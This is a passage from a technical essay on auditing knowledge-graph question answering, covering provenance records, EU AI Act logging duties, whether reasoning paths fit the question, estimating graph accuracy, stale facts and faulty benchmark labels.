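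Recording evidence adds a modest amount of computing time, at least for checks of this kind. Fierro timed Shifty on 45 models of buildings in one format and 19 in another. Producing evidence for every check took a median of 2.07 times as long as producing verdicts alone on the first group and 1.54 times as long on the second. Only 3% to 4% of the checks failed, and explaining just the failures took 1.06 times as long on the first group. These times are for rule-checking on a laptop, without a language model. In question answering, the model calls would probably take most of the time and make the overhead less noticeable. Storing every alternative path would add more overhead on a large graph, where a single question can have dozens of paths.

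### From an answer back to its sources

The triples also need sources, and it helps if different organisations' software can read the links between triples and sources. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web, published a vocabulary for this called PROV. It has three basic types: entities, such as a document or an answer; activities, such as a run of a program; and agents, the people, organisations or software responsible. In the mascot record, the run that answered the question is an activity that used the snapshot, generated the answer and was associated with the company operating the system. A "wasDerivedFrom" link connects each triple to its source. PROV standardises how to state such links, but a valid PROV record can still contain false ones.

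TrustGraph, one working implementation, is a platform that uses a language model to extract triples from documents and then answers questions from them. TrustGraph's *Explainability* describes three separate collections of data in one store, which hold the facts, their origins and the history of each question. The record of a question begins with its text and time, followed by the concepts the system took from it, the places where the search entered the graph and the number of triples it found. The record then gives the triples the model selected, with a written reason for each, and ends with the answer.

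An inspector can follow "wasDerivedFrom" links from a selected triple to a piece of text, then to the page and document it came from. The research systems in the previous section trace answers only as far as the graph. If the triple about Lou Seal's team is wrong, the inspector can read the passage and see whether the mistake came from its author or from the extraction. The link shows only that the model produced the triple while processing that passage, so a person still has to judge whether the passage supports it.

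TrustGraph calls the result "a complete audit trail from answer to source", which is true of the chain of links but not of everything an auditor might want. The model writes the reasons for its selections, so they are self-reports, like the source tags in KG-TRACES. The description says the record includes the number of triples found, but it does not mention a list of the ones the model passed over. It calls the records persistent, which is weaker than tamper-evident, and mentions no hash chain or approvals. These could be added without a different design.

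*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, July 2026) proposes that systems store a judgement along with the evidence. Its standard form for recording a piece of reasoning has fields for the claim, its type, the evidence, the objections, what is missing and the verdict, as well as the versions of the form and of the policy applied in the verdict. Software may add a correction as a new revision but may not overwrite the old record. Under the proposal's operating rule, a system makes no lasting change, such as saving a memory or approving a plan, without such a record.

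In the mascot case, the field for missing evidence could record that nobody had checked whether the graph's list of titles was complete after 2014. The verdict might then be a qualified acceptance, and a program reading the record would have reason to treat the answer more cautiously than if it had only the path. The proposal also requires such a program to reject records in versions it does not understand and never to treat an incomplete record as an acceptance.

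TRACE is so far a specification, and Chang and Chang leave testing a full working system to future work. They compare it to a flight recorder and state that it "does not make the underlying model more correct". They also raise the objection that a language model may fill in many of the fields, and so would be auditing itself. They reply that separate fields give other software something definite to check. That seems right for a field such as a version number, but for one such as "missing evidence", software can confirm only that the model wrote something, not that it correctly identified what was missing.

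### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and systems that form part of regulated products under Annex I. A system that follows links in a graph to help decide who receives a benefit could well be high-risk.

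Article 12, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in operation. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Recording the reference database is the closest the article comes to requiring a graph snapshot.

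The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains that for those, the content of the logs should follow from the system's purpose and a risk assessment. How much that requires is debatable. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and tool calls do not satisfy the article where people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who was supposed to do or check what. If that is correct, even the full mascot record would be inadequate in such a setting, because it does not record what anyone did with the answer.

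Both the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the text for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the text for deployers. Six months is short for a decision that someone may contest a year later. Neither text mentions the data that a log refers to, and an organisation that kept its logs but deleted the old snapshots would have identifiers it could no longer look up.

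Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems. The right applies if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

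A reasoning path could help explain a decision to the person it affects. If a lender refused someone because the graph connected them to a bankrupt company they never worked for, they would see the false link in the path at once. But if the output did not depend on the path, the lender would be giving that person a wrong explanation.

The logging duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays them until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

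The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act, which the amendment did not postpone. It therefore applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline the Parliament updated in October 2026. Its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain, however, because it covers only "high-risk" systems and the amendment also delayed the rules for classifying systems.

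None of these duties requires proof that an answer was correct. Article 12 is about being able to trace how a system operated, and Article 86 is about explaining a decision, which a deployer can do honestly even if the decision turns out to be wrong. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy for its purpose, and its provider to declare that level in the instructions for use. This standard applies to the system as a whole and takes effect on the same delayed dates as the logging duties.

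## Whether the path answers the question that was asked

An inspector with a complete record can read every triple in a path. Even if all the triples are in the graph and true, the path may answer a different question from the one the user asked. A simple test is to turn the path back into a question and compare it with the user's.

*Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example question from Complex WebQuestions: what language do people speak in the region where the newspaper *Khorshid* circulates? Five paths in the graph lead from the newspaper to the labelled answer. One goes through the region to its languages, as the question requires. Another goes in one hop from the newspaper to its own language, so it answers the question "What is the language of *Khorshid*?" instead. The two questions have the same answer here, but they would have different answers for a Polish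 newspaper that circulates in London. A third path goes through the region to films about it, and then to the language of the films. GPT-4o picked the one-hop path when an earlier method had it choose the best of the five.

### Wrong relation, wrong direction, wrong namesake

The one-hop path uses the wrong relation, but a reader can't tell this from the answer alone. Gao and colleagues tested how well a right answer identifies a path that fits the question. They sampled 200 training questions from each of two benchmarks, WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions, all with several paths that reached a labelled answer. Each question's reference path came from the formal query supplied with the benchmark. The path whose end points best matched the labelled answers was the reference path for 71.3% of the WebQSP questions, but only 22.2% of the Complex WebQuestions ones. GPT-4o, which could also consider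 what the relations mean, picked the reference path for 88.6% and 56.5%, respectively.

A path can also follow the right relation in the wrong direction. *Think-on-Graph* prints the paths for a question about who influenced the playwright Arthur Miller and was himself influenced by Lucian, an ancient satirist. The highest-scoring path follows "influenced by" from Miller to Shakespeare to Lucian, which fits the question. The next path follows the same relation from Lucian to Socrates to Parmenides. The answer must be someone Lucian influenced, but this path leads to people who influenced him, directly or indirectly, and doesn't reach Miller. The model scored this path 0.2 and the first 0.75, and answered "Shakespeare", which matches the label.

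A path can fail to answer a question because it is about a different entity with the same name. Prasad, Nagendra and Raghavan (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction and Robust Evidence Retrieval for Indian Knowledge Systems*, built a graph from Indian texts that range from epics to works on medicine and architecture. In the Mahabharata, for example, the god Krishna, the princess Draupadi and the sage Vyasa all bear forms of the name Krishna. The system scores each candidate entity on its name, its type, the text it comes from, and how well its description and relations suit the question. It can pass near-ties to a language model. Prasad and colleagues describe the scores as "hand-designed ranking signals, not calibrated probabilities".

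Namesakes can do more damage while software is building a graph, because it merges entries that seem to describe the same thing. If it merges two namesakes, a path can enter the merged entry through a fact about one person and leave through a fact about the other. The path as a whole is then false, even though each fact in it is true. Prasad and colleagues list incorrect merges among their graph's weaknesses. They also report that some parts of their search apply the direction of a relation inconsistently, and they caution that a connection between two entities does not establish that the path answers the question.

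### An office without a date

The most common conditions in a question, such as a year, a nationality or the word "last", are easy to overlook. In *Clearing the FoG*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026; not the Think-on-Graph team) had to find supporting evidence for a benchmark built on Wikidata, a volunteer-edited public knowledge graph. Software listed the paths between the things named in each question and the labelled answers. A language model then rejected the paths that did not cover every condition.

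One of the rejected paths was for the question "Who was the prime minister of Pakistan in 1999?" It linked candidates only to the office. With a name filled in, it looks like this:

Prime Minister of Pakistan → held by → Nawaz Sharif

Sharif was prime minister for most of 1999, but the same relation also leads to Benazir Bhutto, who had left office in 1996, and to everyone else who has held the post. The path therefore corresponds to the question "Who has been prime minister of Pakistan?" A system could produce the right answer from its training and attach this path to it, and a hurried reader would probably accept the path.

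The year is easy to lose because a triple has room for only two things and one relation, whereas a term of office joins a person, a post and two dates. Wikidata attaches the dates to the triple as extra fields. Freebase creates an unnamed entry for the term and links the person, the post and the dates to that. If software displays the path as a chain of names, the dates can disappear in both cases. Written out in full, the evidence for Sharif has four triples:

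- (Nawaz Sharif, held, term T)
- (term T, post, Prime Minister of Pakistan)
- (term T, began, 17 February 1997)
- (term T, ended, 12 October 1999)

Something must then compare the dates with the question. A term includes part of 1999 if:

start ≤ 31 December 1999 and end ≥ 1 January 1999

Sharif's term passes the test, but Bhutto's second term, from October 1993 to November 1996, fails the second half of it. The start and end dates must also belong to the same term. Sharif served three times, starting in 1990, 1997 and 2013. A system that combined the start of his first term with the end of his third would wrongly conclude that he was prime minister in 1995, when Bhutto was, even though every date in its trail was true.

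Even with the full evidence, the answer depends on how one reads "in 1999". A military coup ended Sharif's term that October, and the post stayed vacant until 2002. If the user meant the end of the year, the correct answer is that there was no prime minister.

A second rejected path was for a question about the town where Justin Bieber grew up. It joined a triple linking Bieber to Canada with one linking Waterloo, Ontario, to Canada. Bieber grew up in Stratford, Ontario, but a path through Canada connects him equally well to any town in the country.

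People largely agree about such cases. Three graduate annotators independently judged 200 of the paths, half of which the model had accepted. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model's verdicts matched the human ones for 93% of the paths. A careful reader therefore seems able to tell whether a path covers the conditions in a question, at least for short factual questions like these.

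### A nationality from memory

In the Pakistan example, a careful reader can see that the path lacks a date. The gap is less obvious when the model fills it. The question from Liu and colleagues about American directors who have worked with Best Actor winners is an example. Two of the paths could be:

Best Actor Oscar → winner → Daniel Day-Lewis → worked with → Steven Spielberg

Best Actor Oscar → winner → Colin Firth → worked with → Tom Hooper

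All four triples are true. Day-Lewis won for *Lincoln*, which Spielberg directed, and Firth won for *The King's Speech*, which Hooper directed. Spielberg is American and Hooper is British, but neither path includes a nationality. If the model fills it in from parametric knowledge and mistakes Hooper for an American, the answer lists both directors. Hooper doesn't belong there, but his path has the same relations in the same order as Spielberg's, so the trail gives a reader no reason to trust one name more than the other.

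One more triple for each director would show which path answers the question. The triple (Steven Spielberg, nationality, United States) completes the first path, and (Tom Hooper, nationality, United Kingdom) rules out the second path. The second chain in Liu and colleagues' system is meant for this kind of check.

The added condition also has to apply to the right people, and here "American" describes the directors, not the actors. To work this out, the system has the model restate the remaining condition as a separate question, "Among all directors, who is from America?", and choose which entity along the chain it concerns. If the model chose the actors by mistake, the query would still run without error and every answer would come with a true triple about nationality, but the query would find directors of any nationality who had worked with American winners.

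Conditions like this are much more common in some benchmarks than in others. Liu and colleagues found an explicit condition in 974 of the 1,000 test questions they used from GrailQA, another benchmark built on Freebase, compared with 402 of 1,639 in WebQSP. They also tested 500 questions with conditions from Complex WebQuestions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Their system gave at least one labelled answer to 68.4% of these questions, compared with 54.2% for Plan-on-Graph, which leaves conditions to the model. Looking up conditions in the graph probably accounts for part of that difference, though the two systems also search in different ways.

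### Imperfect answers with the right path in hand

A model can still draw the wrong answer from a path that fits the question. Gao and colleagues' system offers a way to measure this because it separates planning the paths from choosing the answers. As in Reasoning on Graphs, a trained model plans the paths, here five for each entity named in the question. GPT-4o then chooses the answers from the paths' end points.

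The researchers examined every test question with an imperfect answer, meaning an F1 score below 1. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 1 only if the system returns all the labelled answers and nothing else. They separated cases where no generated path matched the reference path from cases where the system had the reference path but its answer was still imperfect. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from their percentages.

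| | WebQSP | Complex WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 1,628 | 3,531 |
| Imperfect answers | 490 | 1,616 |
| No reference path among those generated | 42.4% (about 208) | 48.5% (about 784) |
| Reference path generated, answer still imperfect | 57.6% (about 282) | 51.5% (about 832) |

On both benchmarks, the system had the reference path in more than half of the imperfect cases, so supplying missing paths would not fix those cases.

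The same figures give a lower limit on how often the system has the reference path but still answers imperfectly. On WebQSP, it lacked the path on at least 208 questions, so it had the path on at most 1,420. It answered about 282 of those imperfectly, which is at least 20%. The same calculation for Complex WebQuestions gives at least 30%. An inspector who finds the right path in a trail should therefore still check that the path leads to the answer given.

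However, "imperfect" answers include nearly complete ones. About half of the WebQSP questions have more than one labelled answer, and leaving out one name from a list of ten is enough to put a question in the table. GPT-4o also had to pick the fitting path out of several, since the system did not mark it. A question with two conditions may need the end points of two paths, so a single matching path may not have been enough. Gao and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's inability to "identify or compose the correct answers", which covers both picking the right path and combining paths.

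### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) had earlier measured the reverse case, a right answer after bad reasoning, in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*. They tested six language models, from small open ones to ChatGPT, on 1,421 questions from Complex WebQuestions and 1,813 from GrailQA, all requiring at least two hops. The models had no graph to consult. They wrote out their reasoning step by step before answering, which is called a chain of thought, and the researchers then converted it into a path.

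For each written step, software searched Freebase for the closest triple and scored the match:

score = (similarity of meaning + match of subject + match of object) / 3

A score below 0.7 counted as a factual error. The software then checked that each step began where the last one ended and that the path connected the question to the labelled answer.

The six models' F1 scores were higher for answers than for reasoning, by an average of 15.8 points on Complex WebQuestions and 16.4 points on GrailQA. ChatGPT scored 49.9 for answers and 37.1 for reasoning on Complex WebQuestions, and 23.7 and 4.2 on GrailQA. Vicuna, an open model, had the widest gap, scoring 44.5 for answers and 15.9 for reasoning on Complex WebQuestions.

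Part of the gap comes from the measuring method. Two human experts reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses to Complex WebQuestions and found that the software recognised only about 84% of the valid reasoning, although it was right about 95% of the time when it called reasoning valid. If those 100 responses are typical, correcting for both errors would raise ChatGPT's reasoning score from 37 to about 42 and shrink the gap from 13 points to about 8.

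Nguyen and colleagues also report that the gap widens as models get larger. Their GrailQA results broadly agree, but on Complex WebQuestions ChatGPT's gap is 12.7 points, smaller than a seven-billion-parameter model's 13.1. Their software counted any connected path from the question to the labelled answer as valid, whether or not the relations fit the question, so it would have accepted the one-hop *Khorshid* path.

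Later studies give the model a graph to search, so their figures are not comparable, but they also find that correct answers and correct reasoning do not always go together. Gao and colleagues found that answers were imperfect even with the reference path. Sun, Zhao and colleagues found that systems often answered correctly without retrieving all the supporting triples, even after training that rewarded correct answers. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well make fewer such mistakes.

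### When another path is just as good

A path may differ from the reference path and still be valid, because a graph often stores the same information in several ways. This weakens all the comparisons with a reference.

The WebQSP question "Who were Demeter's siblings?" has one labelled answer, Zeus, which the reference path reaches through Freebase's sibling relation. Another path goes from Demeter to her parents and then to their children, and it reaches Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus. Gao and colleagues call this path "spurious", but it fits the definition of a sibling, and all five are Demeter's siblings in Greek mythology. It therefore gives a better answer than the reference path. A system that returned all five names would still get an F1 score of only 0.33, because four of them are not labelled as answers, and its answer would be counted as imperfect in the table.

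Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, present almost the same route as an example of valid reasoning. To find Justin Bieber's brother, they go from Justin to his father, Jeremy, and from Jeremy to his child Jaxon. This path also has a small gap, because the same relations lead to Jeremy's daughters and back to Justin. To identify a brother, it would also have to establish that Jaxon is male and exclude Justin himself.

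Sun and colleagues tried to measure how often Think-on-Graph found routes of its own. For the questions it answered correctly, they compared the relations in its paths with those in the reference query:

overlap = (number of reference relations that also appear in the paths) / (number of reference relations)

On average across three benchmarks, the overlap was complete for about 30% of the correct answers and zero for about 21%. The researchers took the cases with zero overlap as a sign that the system had discovered new paths to the answer.

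That is possible, but the measure can't establish it. It compares only the names of relations, so the path from Lucian to Parmenides scores the same as the one from Miller to Lucian. By the paper's own analysis, roughly 20% of the correct answers also relied entirely on parametric knowledge. In those cases, the recorded paths may have differed from the reference because they were irrelevant. The paper does not report how many of the answers with zero overlap relied entirely on parametric knowledge.

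One of the new routes that Sun and colleagues single out answers a question about the spring-training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies, the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The reference path uses a relation specific to training grounds. Think-on-Graph went from the mascot to the team and then followed a general stadium relation to Bright House Field, the labelled answer. As with the St. Louis Cardinals' two stadiums, that relation covers both training grounds and home grounds, so the path answers the question only for a reader who already knows that Bright House Field is a training ground.

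## Whether the facts in the graph are true and current

A path can fit the question exactly and still lead to a wrong answer, because the graph itself can be wrong. Wikidata still listed the headquarters of the streaming company Roku as Los Gatos, California, years after Roku moved to San Jose in 2019. A system that used this triple to answer "Where is Roku based?" would name the wrong place. Its trail would still look correct, with the right company, the right relation and an identifiable snapshot of the graph, and the source might be a real web page from 2018.

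The Roku triple appeared in an audit in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper that estimates the size of language models from the facts they know. The audit checked questions based on Wikidata, chosen to cover less familiar facts, against Wikipedia and primary sources. About 75% of the questions about headquarters had out-of-date answers. Because the questions were a selected and difficult set, this figure can't be used as the error rate for Wikidata or for all its headquarters triples. It does show that many answers for a single relation can be out of date, even in a graph that many people maintain.

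### Where false triples come from

The simplest reason a triple can be false is that its source is wrong. If a newspaper misprints a birth year and an editor copies it into the graph, the triple is false even though it cites the newspaper accurately.

Editors also misuse relations. Wikidata's "creator" relation for sculptures often leads to the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the sculptor. The same audit found Giacometti's *L'Homme qui marche I* credited to Susse Frères. A system that followed this link to find the artist's other works would return bronzes by several sculptors, each with a two-hop path. People can also insert false triples deliberately, and nothing in a path that uses one distinguishes it from other paths.

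A language model can extract a wrong triple from an accurate source. *GraphMERT* (2025), which builds a graph of medical facts about diabetes, describes a model that chose relations because their names resembled the wording of the text, regardless of what they mean in the graph. The citation then leads to a real passage that does not support the triple.

One new kind of graph takes its facts from a language model instead of source text. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, prompted GPT-5.1 for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then for facts about the entities in those facts, and so on, to build GPTKB 2.0, which has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. A path through it is grounded in the graph, but every triple is the model's parametric knowledge. The triples have no sources attached, so an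 inspector can trace an error back to the model but no further.

For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues also checked 100 cases in which the software had merged a new name into an existing entry, and 9 of the merges were wrong. Failing to merge entries causes errors too. In a version of the graph that identified entities by name alone, 365 entities were listed as members of the eurozone. The finished graph lists 30, and the real number is 21. Most of the extra members in the finished graph appear because it sometimes treats a country and its government as separate entities. Someone who followed a single membership link might find nothing wrong with it, but a system that counted the links would get the wrong number.

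### Facts that expire

A true triple can become false when the world changes. *EMERGE* (2025), a benchmark for keeping graphs up to date, uses the example of the novelist Kate Lehrer, who was married to the journalist Jim Lehrer from 1960 until his death in 2020. The triple (Kate Lehrer, spouse, Jim Lehrer) is still worth keeping, but a system should no longer use it to answer who her current spouse is. It is less obvious what to do with the triple for Jim Lehrer's residence in Washington, D.C., which is out of date but still useful to a reader who wants to know where he lived.

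Dates would remove most of the doubt about whether a fact is still true. Wikidata stores them in fields called qualifiers. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) reports that about 332 million of Wikidata's 1.62 billion statements, or roughly 20%, had qualifiers in January 2025. Many of the others, such as birthplaces, need no date because they don't expire. But if a fact that can expire has no dates, a reader can't tell from the path whether it still holds.

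Updates also take time. *ODKE+* (2025) describes a system that looks for new facts on recently edited web pages, and reports that facts appeared on Wikipedia an average of 69 days before they reached Wikidata. Its list of properties that commonly go stale includes population, net worth and unmarried partner, but also date of birth, which does not change, so some of those entries were presumably missing or wrong from the start. Answering from a stored snapshot of the graph adds further delay.

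### How researchers estimate a graph's accuracy

Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, define the accuracy of a graph as the share of its triples that are true:

μ = (number of true triples) / (number of triples)

Nobody can check hundreds of millions of triples by hand. Researchers therefore draw a random sample of n triples, have people judge each one, and use the share judged true, p̂, as their estimate. The simplest 95% confidence interval, known as the Wald interval, is:

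p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Human annotators searched the web for evidence on 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 and judged 189 of them (94.5%) true. The formula gives a margin of 3.2 percentage points, for an interval of 91.3% to 97.7%.

The Wald interval is unreliable near 100%, where many graphs are. If annotators judge 30 triples and accept all of them, the formula gives 100% with a margin of zero, as though 30 triples had settled the matter for the whole graph. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, it is:

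[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 30 out of 30, this gives 88.6% to 100%, and for GPTKB 2.0 it gives 90.4% to 96.9%.

The "95%" means that if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy, not that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Marchesin and Silvello recommend Bayesian credible intervals instead. To calculate one, researchers start with an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and update it with the judgements. Given that assumption, a 95% credible interval does have a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy.

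None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the judges. The results also depend on what the judges are shown. In an earlier trial for GPTKB 2.0, judges who did not see entity descriptions accepted only 83.5% of 200 triples from the same model. Without a description, a judge can't easily tell whether a fact about "Munich" concerns the city or the 2005 film.

A usable estimate of a graph's accuracy is fairly cheap. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026), in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, kept sampling until the margin of error fell to five percentage points. They judged up to three triples about each entity they drew, since an annotator has to identify the entity only once. They needed an average of 116 triples for one graph and 224 for another. With three experts judging each triple, they estimated the total cost at about $2,000 for the first graph and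 $3,800 for the second.

The number of judgements needed hardly depends on the size of the graph, so the same method works for billions of triples. But an estimate for the whole graph is a poor guide to the accuracy of any one relation. GPTKB 2.0 has more than 207,000 relations, and a sample of 200 triples misses nearly all of them. To check a particular relation, such as headquarters, an auditor has to sample triples that use it.

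### What the samples show

| Graph | Triples judged | Share true | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO2 | 1,386, about people, organisations, countries and films | 99% | Crowd workers |
| NELL | 1,860, about sports | 91% | Crowd workers |
| DBpedia, October 2015 version | 9,344, on many topics | 85% | At least three lay workers per triple |
| GPTKB 2.0 | 200, drawn at random | 94.5% | Annotators with web evidence |

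YAGO2 and DBpedia draw heavily on Wikipedia, while NELL is a program that collects facts from web pages. Marchesin and Silvello use the first three figures in the table as reference values. The figures can't be used to rank the graphs, because the samples cover different topics and the judges followed different rules. The YAGO2 and NELL samples are about ten years old and were collected for *KGEval* (2016), an early method for estimating accuracy. The DBpedia sample comes from *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024). Its framework gives priority to facts that are useful to other software, so the 85% figure may not hold for a triple picked at random.

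Language models can err in either direction when they judge a graph's accuracy, so there is no simple way to correct their estimates. When Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello asked four open models about the same DBpedia triples without giving them any sources, the accuracy estimates based on the models' verdicts ranged from 47% to 72%. The 2024 study, by contrast, found that language models overestimate accuracy. Newer models may do better.

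### From one triple to a whole path

A path is true only if all its triples are. If each triple is true with probability p and errors are independent, the probability that all k triples are true is pᵏ. For three hops and p = 0.95:

0.95³ ≈ 0.86

So about one path in seven would contain a false step, in a graph where only one triple in twenty is false.

| Accuracy of one triple | Two hops | Three hops |
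|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

Errors often share a cause. One editor may copy several facts from the same bad source, and one wrongly merged entry can introduce errors into many paths. *KGEval* uses such connections between facts to infer whether triples are correct from people's judgments of related ones.

Dependence between errors has a limited effect on the probability that a whole path is true. If each of three triples is true with probability 0.95, the probability that all three are true is between 0.85 and 0.95. It is 0.85 (1 − 3 × 0.05) if no path contains more than one false triple, about 0.86 if errors are independent, and 0.95 if false triples always occur together. Assuming independence therefore gives a figure close to the worst case, and clustered errors make it more likely that a whole path is true.

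A more serious problem is that 0.95 is an average over the whole graph and may be wrong for the particular relations a path uses. Suppose that two triples in a path each have a 0.95 chance of being true, and the third is a headquarters triple from a set as stale as the one in the audit, where only about a quarter were current. The chance that the whole path is true is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.23.

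Even so, a path with a false step can end at a true answer. Suppose the question is which state Roku has its headquarters in. The path is:

Roku → headquarters → Los Gatos → state → California

The first triple is out of date, but the answer is still correct because San Jose is also in California. The audit found the same kind of error for Vista Outdoor, a sporting goods maker. Wikidata placed the company in Clearfield, Utah, after it had moved to Anoka, Minnesota, so the same two relations lead to the wrong state. A reader can't tell from the paths alone which of the two errors is harmless.

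The probability of a true path is therefore not the probability of a correct answer. If the path is otherwise sound and a share s of the paths with false steps still end at the right answer, the chance of a correct answer is:

0.86 + 0.14s

If s were one half, the result would be 0.93. The graph does not show s, which will vary with the question. When the graph contains errors, coarse answers such as a state or a continent are more likely to still be correct than exact ones such as a town or a date.

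### An audit of the benchmarks

False and expired facts also affect the tests that researchers use to show path methods work. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked question–answer pairs from 16 benchmarks by hand. Two annotators reviewed each pair and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 52% of 100 sampled WebQSP answers correct, along with 49.33% of 300 from Complex WebQuestions and 30% of 60 from GrailQA.

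The samples are small, so the Wilson intervals are wide, at 42% to 62% for WebQSP and 44% to 55% for Complex WebQuestions. Even the upper ends are low for an answer key.

Some answer labels in the WebQSP benchmark were wrong from the start. It lists 1984 as the year Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, but he debuted that year and returned in 1995. Other labels are out of date. The benchmark lists Ollanta Humala as president of Peru, although he left office in 2016, and Lamar Odom as Khloé Kardashian's husband, although she divorced him the same year. Some labels are incomplete, and some questions have no clear answer. For example, one question is what George Wilson does for a living, but several well-known people and characters have that name.

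These percentages do not measure the accuracy of Freebase, the graph behind both benchmarks, because a label can be wrong even when every triple involved is true, for example if an annotator misread the question. Some of the verdicts are also harsh, because a label that was true when it was written but is now outdated isn't a mistake in the same sense as the one about Jordan.

Even so, the expired labels agree with the graph. Freebase has not been maintained since 2016, so a system that follows its marriage link from Kardashian will reach Odom, show a grounded path and score a point. A model that learned of the divorce in training and answers that she has no husband loses the point. Path methods may therefore outperform unaided models partly because they agree more closely with an old database. The mascot question happens to avoid this problem because the Giants have not won a title since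 2014, so Freebase's latest title for them is still correct.

About 30 papers from 2023 to 2025 tested their methods on one or both of these benchmarks. Accuracy in these papers means that the answers matched the labels. In one of the best results reported earlier, KG-TRACES matched a label on about 87% of WebQSP questions. If 52% of all the labels are correct, and matching a wrong label means giving a wrong answer, then between 39% and 65% of the system's answers were true. The low figure assumes that every mismatch fell on a question with a correct label, and the high figure assumes that every mismatch was a true answer that contradicted a wrong label. The high figure would rise if many of the rejected labels were only incomplete, because an answer that matches an incomplete label can be true, but 87% would still not be an estimate of how often the system was right.

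Comparisons between two systems are more reliable than their individual scores, since both are graded against the same faulty labels. A large difference probably reflects a real difference in accuracy, but a difference of a point or two could arise because one system matches Freebase's errors more closely.

Zhang and colleagues built a replacement, KGQAGen-10k, from a recent copy of Wikidata. A language model writes each question together with a formal query, and software keeps the question only if the query returns the expected answers. This ensures only that the answers are in Wikidata, which may be wrong, so the researchers also checked 300 by hand and found 289 (96.3%) correct. Anyone can rerun the queries later to find answers that have changed.

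Both this result and the stale headquarters come from Wikidata, and the choice of topics probably explains much of the difference between them. The new questions start from subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider vital, and about 60% concern the arts or astronomy, where facts seldom change. If each answer needed two triples and an error in either made it wrong, 96.3% would imply that about 98% of the triples were true. That is a reasonable guess for facts about well-known paintings and planets, but not for company addresses.

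On the new benchmark, counting answers that match the label in meaning, GPT-4o's top answer was correct for 57.5% of questions without a graph and 63.0% with Think-on-Graph, a modest gain. The figure rose to 92.2% when GPT-4o received the supporting triples directly, so good evidence helps a lot when a system can find it.

### Correcting a triple

False facts are easier to correct in a graph than in a language model. A false triple is in a known place, so someone who finds it can correct it. An editor who corrects Roku's headquarters in Wikidata also corrects the path for every system that later takes a new copy. Developers can retrain a language model that has learned a false fact, or try to adjust it, but it is hard to confirm that they have corrected that fact everywhere and changed nothing else.

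Graphs can also keep the old fact without presenting it as current. As *WiDiff* (2026) explains, each Wikidata statement has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated, so San Jose can become the preferred value while Los Gatos remains as history. The edit history can show when the change happened. For an auditor, keeping both values is much better than replacing the old one. *StaleBench* (2026), which studies outdated facts in the stored memory of AI systems, warns that overwriting is "the wrong mechanism" where the history is the record, and that a false merge cannot be undone after overwriting.

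Extraction errors are easier to correct if the model outputs the source passage along with each triple, an option that *TRIAGE* (2026) describes. GPTKB 2.0 has no such passages. Its owners could edit a single triple, but to update the whole graph they would need to add a way to detect stale facts or rebuild it from a newer model. The first build took 70 days and cost about $7,000 in model calls.

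An error in the graph gets corrected only if somebody notices it. Roku's old Los Gatos address stayed in Wikidata for years, although anyone could have changed it. Correcting the graph also doesn't change what a model learned in training, so the model may still answer "Los Gatos" even when the path shows the new address.

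## What it means when the graph holds no path

A missing triple gives an auditor no claim to check against an outside source, as a false triple would. Suppose a system answers "2014" to the mascot question and the graph doesn't link the Giants to a 2014 title. Either the Giants did not win that year, or they did and nobody added the title to the graph.

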